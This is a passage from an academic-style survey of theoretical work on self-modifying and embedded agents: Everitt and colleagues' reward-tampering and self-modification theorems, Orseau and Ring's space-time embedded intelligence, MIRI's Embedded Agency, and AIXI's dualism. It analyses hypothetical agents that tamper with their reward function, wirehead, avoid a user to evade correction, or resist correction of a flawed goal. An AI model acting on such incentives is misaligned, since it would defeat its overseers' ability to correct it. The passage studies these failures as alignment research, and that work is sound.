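The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ assumes that the agent's current policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself, while $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$ assumes that each new policy takes over when the agent adopts it. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their current utility function, but only the realistic agent accounts for how a modification will change its later actions.

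The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that makes its utility function always return 1. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that normal play earns 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 5. The hedonistic agent values the change at 10, the highest total possible, and types the command. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well either way, so it values both options at 5 and has no preference. The realistic agent predicts that, after the change, it would have no reason to prefer one move to another. If such play earned 0.1 per step, the change would be worth about 1, so the agent would leave its utility function unchanged.

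Everitt and colleagues proved a general theorem for each type of agent and concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects and judges them by its current utility function. The "only if" half is correct when read as a warning about risk. A hedonistic agent can always get the maximum value by rewriting its utility function, even if it foresees its later actions. An ignorant agent might seriously damage itself, but only because it is indifferent to self-modification.

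For the "if" half, they proved that any policy a realistic agent adopts will act as well as the original, judged by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true for ignorant agents, but the new theorem covers all optimal policies. It also means that designers don't have to punish self-modification, so the agent can still make useful changes such as speeding up its code.

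But the theorem assumes that an agent's modifications affect the utility it assigns and what it observes only through its later actions. This assumption excludes the Simpleton Gambit. Everitt and colleagues describe Orseau and Ring's value functions as equivalent to the realistic ones, yet Orseau and Ring's agents accept the gambit, because an environment that reads their code can reward them for changing it. An agent that anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its current goals can therefore still give up its intelligence when others can see its code.

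The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) instead studies agents that must prove a change safe before they make it. "Harmless" means harmless by the initial utility function, so if the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist correction. It may also switch off its own exploration if exploring lowers its expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports who won, which is the delusion box problem again.

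### Current-reward-function optimisation

The later reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues applies the same distinction to agents whose reward function is a piece of software in the world. A standard reinforcement learner maximises the rewards it will receive, so a future state counts for whatever the reward function in force at that time pays out. The remedy is to score every future state with the reward function in force now:

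$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here $k$ is the present step, $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function's settings at that step. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. They think Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing the Gödel machine. They cite Orseau and Ring, Daniel Dewey and the 2016 paper for discussions of the same solution.

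Dewey's *Learning What to Value* appeared in the same 2011 volume as Orseau and Ring's papers. His observation-utility agents apply a utility function to their history of actions and observations instead of collecting a reward signal. They judge the future by their present utility function, so by that measure they would gain nothing from swapping it for an easier one. Orseau and Ring were therefore one of several sources for this principle. In their work it was a line in the agent's initial program, and they did not particularly emphasise it as a defence against tampering.

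An agent that always uses its current reward function may still act inconsistently over time, because its user may change the function. It could spend the morning pushing rocks into a goal area and the afternoon pushing them out again. Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering if it plans for this time inconsistency, and TI-ignoring if it plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions.

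They compare the designs on a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One tile sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond, either +1 or −1. The agent flips a setting by stepping on its tile. The user wants diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks. If the agent passes the user's tile, the user corrects both settings.

The standard agent sets both rewards to +1, avoids the user and collects everything. The TI-considering agent judges the future by its initial settings, which favour rocks. A later self that pursued diamonds would do worse by those settings, so the agent leaves the tiles alone, avoids the user to evade correction, and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent also starts out pursuing rocks, but it plans as if its goal will stay the same whatever the user does, so it has no reason to detour around the user. The user corrects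 its settings, and it then gathers diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues took this method from *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which Orseau wrote with Stuart Armstrong in 2016. Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that would not learn to avoid or seek interruption, so they used algorithms whose objective leaves out the effect of interruption on later behaviour. This influence on the reward-tampering paper is separate from that of Orseau's work with Ring. The same line of research suggests that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best known actions will follow it, may be naturally TI-ignoring. Some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering.

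The TI-ignoring agent has much the same form as the ignorant agent of 2016. This design was seen then as a source of accidental self-damage and later as a way to keep an agent open to correction. Both descriptions are right, and Everitt and colleagues say the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

### What the claims assume

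Claim 1 is that a standard agent may have an incentive to tamper with its reward function. The claim needs no special assumptions, but it establishes only that such an incentive is possible. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward has nothing to gain by tampering.

According to Claim 2, a TI-considering agent's only possible incentive regarding its reward function is to preserve it. This depends on three assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It must carry no information about how the world will develop. Finally, rewards must depend on the state of the world, regardless of which reward function the agent has later.

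If others can inspect the reward function, the privacy assumption fails, and the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The Simpleton Gambit exploits the same weakness. The second assumption fails if the user's reaction to a changed reward function would reveal something useful, which gives the agent a reason to provoke that reaction. If the third assumption fails, the agent can value a particular future reward function for its own sake, and so has a direct reason to install it.

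Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function at all. The claim needs only the first and third assumptions, because the agent plans as if its later selves will never see the new function and so could not learn from it.

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but cannot prepare for them. Claims 4 and 5 concern agents that do prepare, by treating the reward function as something to learn. These agents might steer the learning towards an easy goal, so they must not be able to shift its expected result. Armstrong, Orseau and others called learning processes that meet this condition uninfluenceable in a 2020 paper.

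In one design, direct learning, the agent pursues the reward function the user intends and treats what the user says or does as evidence about it. On the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user's tile as soon as possible. According to Claim 4, the agent's only incentive regarding the evidence is to make it more informative, provided that the evidence is private, carries no information about how the world develops and doesn't itself determine the reward. Even then, the agent might interrogate the user forcefully to get information. It also relies on the designers' account of how the user's behaviour reflects the user's wishes. If that account is wrong, the agent may misread corrupted evidence or dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

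In the other design, the agent pursues the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. If the safe policy on the grid is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent can work out that the user would have asked for diamonds, and it gathers them. By Claim 5, which rests on the same three assumptions as Claim 2, this agent's only incentive is to make its actual reward function more informative about the hypothetical one. The agent must be able to predict what would have happened under the safe policy, which requires stable causes that it can learn. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

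Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches in an agent that learns its reward function but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the learning process with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no incentive to prevent this.

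## Agents computed by their environment: space-time embedded intelligence, "Embedded Agency" and AIXI's dualism

The agents in Orseau and Ring's 2011 papers needed an executor outside the world to run their code. A year later, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removed the executor. Orseau and Ring wanted an equation whose solution could run on a real computer, and they built it by changing an existing measure of intelligence in three steps.

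### From bounded agents to embedded ones

The measure comes from Shane Legg, who scored an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI gets the top score because the measure ignores how much computation an agent needs. Orseau and Ring first added Russell's idea of judging a program by what it achieves on a given machine. The agent gets $\tilde t$ computing steps per interaction and $\tilde l$ bits of space for both its code and its working memory. Within those limits, it must produce an action and the program it will run next. If it takes too long, default values are used instead. The best such agent would be an ordinary program, although no computer can carry out the search for it.

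Next, they moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which they called space embedding. As with the mortal agents of 2011, the environment determines the agent's next version. Separate actions and observations then become unnecessary, because the environment can write observations directly into the agent's memory and read actions from it. Under space embedding, no reinforcement learner can do at least as well as every other in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

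At the previous stage, an outside oracle still ran the agent's code. In space-time embedding, the last stage, the environment runs it. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes that tape like any other. The time limit $\tilde t$ disappears because the environment now determines how much the agent computes. The space limit $\tilde l$, which represents the number of bits programmers are prepared to write, remains only for the starting program, since the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. After the first step, the agent can grow or shrink as the environment allows.

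The final definition is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\,\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\,\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's whole state at step $t$, both code and memory, and $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of its earlier states. $\Pi$ is the set of all possible states, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains those that fit in $\tilde l$ bits. The probability $\rho$ describes how the world turns one state of the agent into the next, so it covers both the laws of physics and the agent's own thinking. The utility $u$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ set how much each step counts. The value of a history is the average, over the agent's possible next states, of the weighted utility at that step plus the value of what follows.

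AIXI's formula takes a maximum in every cycle, whereas the formula for space-time embedded intelligence takes only one, at the start. Once the program is running, the environment computes everything after that. Orseau and Ring concluded that only whoever writes the starting program makes a genuine choice, and added that the programmers are part of the environment too.

### The agent with a heart

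Their example is set in a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells. Some of them form a pattern called its "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average.

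Suppose there are only two candidates and discounting is negligible. One square sits still and has a 10% chance of losing its heart at each step, so it can expect 9 more steps. The other starts by building a shield. Building it has a 40% chance of destroying the heart immediately, but if the heart survives, the risk falls to 2% at each later step. This square can expect 0.6 × 50 = 30 steps, so it wins. Neither square has to contain a description of its heart or a wish to protect it, because the utility function is part of the measure and may not be represented in the winning program.

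The agent's boundary is equally loosely defined. The heart may drift away from the original cells, and the utility function could even count the live cells in the whole grid. Orseau and Ring saw this as an advantage because it let them ask formally what an agent is, where it ends and what it means for one to die.

An embedded agent also has a problem with self-reference. Its calculations change the environment, so when it works out the consequences of its actions, it has to include the consequences of working them out. Orseau and Ring scored each starting program by what would happen if the environment ran it and chose the one with the highest score, without specifying how the agent should handle self-reference. The chosen program may handle it fully, partly or not at all, depending on what is best in its environment.

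This approach needs $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring admitted that "we greatly lack insight" into it. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the framework elegant and able to express any way of embedding an agent. But the framework assumes nothing about how the agent observes its surroundings, so it has no rule for working out $\rho$ from observations, and Hibbard concluded that it could not be the basis of a solution. This criticism is fair if the equation is meant as a design for an agent, but less so if it is meant to state what a designer is trying to find.

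### Putting the designer back into the world

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up the model within two years. Fallenstein and Soares used its name in the title of their 2014 paper and argued that the equation also describes the task of a self-improving AI choosing its next version. AIXI assumes that its future versions will maximise reward, but in Orseau and Ring's framework those versions are just another part of the environment, so the agent has to convince itself that they will behave well.

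Fallenstein and Soares simplified the model to one observation and one action. The action includes the state in which the agent leaves itself, so the agent chooses whether to keep or change its code. They also included a probability that the boundary between agent and environment is about to break down. Their agent has a safe fallback action and a clever but untrusted component, the suggester. The suggester proposes an action with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action.

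The difficulty comes when the suggester proposes a successor that works in the same way. To approve it, the agent must show that whatever the successor proves is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency, so the agent cannot approve a successor that uses the same theory. This is the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares showed that it also affects Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

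Adding an axiom that the successor is trustworthy makes the theory inconsistent. It also leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button, no matter when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have proved that it will be pressed later, so waiting seems safe. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

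One partial solution gives each successor a slightly weaker theory, but an agent that starts seven levels above the weakest theory can rewrite itself only seven times. A better solution uses an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which can be used to prove the next one sound for a restricted class of statements, such as that the AI will not destroy the world before any given time. Fallenstein and Soares regarded finding a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. Orseau and Ring had avoided self-reference by selecting the agent from outside, but it returned when an agent inside the world had to make the selection.

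In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) divided the subject into two problems. In the induction problem, an agent must use its senses to infer a universe that contains and computes it. In the interaction problem, it must learn to achieve complex goals in that universe. Soares started from Solomonoff's and Hutter's versions of these problems and examined what goes wrong when the agent is part of the environment.

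### "Embedded Agency"

MIRI's best-known account of the subject began in 2018 as a series of illustrated forum posts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. AIXI is their model of Alexei. They divide Emmy's difficulties into four entangled subproblems:

- Decision theory asks how she can compare actions when her choice is itself a fact about the world.
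- Embedded world-models are models of a world that is larger than she is.
- Robust delegation means making sure that successors, including her own future self, serve her goals.
- Subsystem alignment means keeping her own parts from working against her.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the list as largely a reworking of an earlier MIRI research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein.

"Embedded Agency" mentions Orseau and Ring in one short passage on world-models. Demski and Garrabrant object there that AIXI defines rationality only by means of an agent much bigger than its environment. They say the 2012 paper offers a way of thinking about this, but relies on "a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside" and selects an agent to put into it. Embedded agents cannot step outside the universe to decide how to think.

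"Embedded Agency" shows why this matters with its five-and-ten problem, although it does not connect the problem with Orseau and Ring. An agent that knows its own source code can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that $5 is the better choice, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Löb's theorem guarantees that there is a proof that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and given enough time, the agent will find it and take the $5. The statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is then true, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true.

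A designer outside the universe can solve the problem easily by running a program that takes $5 and one that takes $10, comparing the results and picking the second. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, anyone who can swap one agent for another has already divided the world into an agent and a hole where the agent goes, and making that division is most of the difficulty. The 2012 equation has such a hole at $\pi_1$.

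The objection describes the equation correctly, and Orseau and Ring would probably accept the description. They were writing for people who want to build an AI and who do choose its starting program. But those people are embedded agents too and cannot compute $V$. The equation defines the best program but does not show how anyone inside the world could recognise it.

*Embedded Agency* also discusses wireheading, for which it cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Its references include Dewey's paper from the same conference volume as Orseau and Ring's 2011 papers, and the corrupted-reward paper that Orseau co-wrote, but neither of the 2011 papers themselves.

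### Can AIXI learn that it can die?

People on the forum LessWrong had been arguing about how much harm AIXI's dualism would do. In *The Problem with AIXI* and an earlier post, Bensinger (2014) considered it a basic flaw. In his example, an AIXI robot drops an anvil on its head to see what happens. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that go on producing percepts, so it can predict what it will see after the anvil lands, but not whether it will still exist. Bensinger argued that adding programs that stop would not help, because the instruction to stop takes extra bits and a living agent has no experience of stopping that could outweigh them.

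Bensinger quoted Ring and Orseau's account of the delusion box in the earlier post, in a note about AIXI seizing its reward circuit. That post's references did not include the 2012 paper.

Bensinger also published replies from three anonymous AIXI specialists. One saw no real difference between receiving no more percepts and permanently seeing a black screen with the worst possible reward, an outcome AIXI can predict. The specialist added that AIXI can cope with many changes to its hardware without knowing the hardware is its own. For example, a fault that gives one action the effect of another from cycle 718 onwards is just a different computable environment. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* imagined an AIXI running on several machines in different places. Each time it lost a machine, it would lose its senses and limbs in that place, and could learn from this what losing all of them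 would mean.

These replies seem right about the agent's body, and Orseau had made a similar point about anvils in his interview with Muehlhauser. The replies also weaken the argument about extra bits, because a program that already models the robot's camera as a physical object can predict a black screen when the camera breaks.

Damage to the agent's reasoning is harder to deal with. Soares's *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014) describes two games that AIXI*tl*, the computable version of AIXI, would lose if it ran on a physical robot. In the Precommitment game, the robot has goods worth $1 and a trader has goods worth $100. The trader will swap only if the first eight registers of the robot's computer contain a simple program that commits it to handing over its goods. AIXI*tl* controls only the output register, so it can never write that program, however often it plays. A short fixed program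 wins easily. As in the Simpleton Gambit, the environment reads the agent's code.

The HeatingUp game has two players, neither of whom needs to read code. They get 2 points each if they cooperate. The robot can get 3 by exploiting its partner, but finding out how takes a long calculation that heats its hardware. A wary partner that detects the heat will defect, leaving both with 1. A sensible robot would therefore avoid calculating, but AIXI*tl* can't, because it works through a vast number of programs before every move.

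One commenter proposed running AIXI*tl* inside a larger program that would treat its outputs as new code for the robot and restore AIXI*tl* from a backup afterwards. Soares agreed that some variant might work, but thought this was a backward way to study self-modification when researchers could use models designed for it. His post names Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence as one such model that MIRI had turned to.

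Another commenter argued that AIXI would come to favour programs that simulate a robot very like itself. Soares answered that it would still give up nothing to protect its code from a cosmic ray, because it assumes it will go on choosing as AIXI does. AIXI's formula supports him. Suppose that heat makes the chip choose a bad action, and the agent's history records that action as its own. AIXI can learn that its arm is faulty, but it will not conclude that it is prone to bad choices, because it treats past actions as given and assumes it will choose the best available action in every future cycle.

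### Agents that predict their own actions

An obvious remedy is to make the agent predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the most direct version joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so a program gains weight by fitting both. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail because none of the agent's hypotheses could reproduce the process that generates its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

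Wyeth and Hutter used a very simple environment that returns each action as the next percept, so an action of 1 produces a percept of 1. They proved that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never learns this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because it takes the actions as input, and a very short program can copy them.

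The failure depends on a detail of Solomonoff's prior. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. If joint AIXI rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. It is unknown whether it can learn random environments this way. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequences itself, so the proof of failure does not show that it would behave badly in practice.

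Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach based on reflective oracles, which MIRI researchers developed in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. Such a program could use the oracle to predict its own output and then output the opposite, contradicting the prediction. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering such questions at random, in this case with even odds.

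With a reflective oracle, AIXI becomes the same kind of program as its hypotheses, so they can include worlds that contain it. A computer can approximate some reflective oracle ever more closely, but no one has shown that it can do the same for AIXI itself. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, however, and it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that Orseau and Ring's model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Hibbard raised much the same doubt in 2014. The results about reflective AIXI depend on structure that Orseau and Ring deliberately removed, such as a fixed exchange of actions and percepts.

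*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper that Hutter co-wrote, also keeps that exchange. Its agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes the agent together with everything around it. Reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among the possibilities. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

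This changes how it plays the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Classical game theory recommends defecting, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. An agent that thinks the other player will match its choice with probability $p$ expects $2p$ from cooperating and $p + 3(1-p)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $p$ is above 3/4, as it is against an exact copy, where $p$ is 1. Meulemans and colleagues also proved that a prior favouring simple universes leads agents to expect such similarities, because a universe of similar agents takes fewer bits to describe.

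Recent work on universal agents, such as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), still cites Orseau and Ring's two 2012 papers. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) also uses the idea of an environment that computes its agent. It models the environment as a universal computer whose state changes carry out each step of the agent's algorithm. It treats the agent's behaviour as a finite string and measures that string's complexity using the environment itself as the reference machine.
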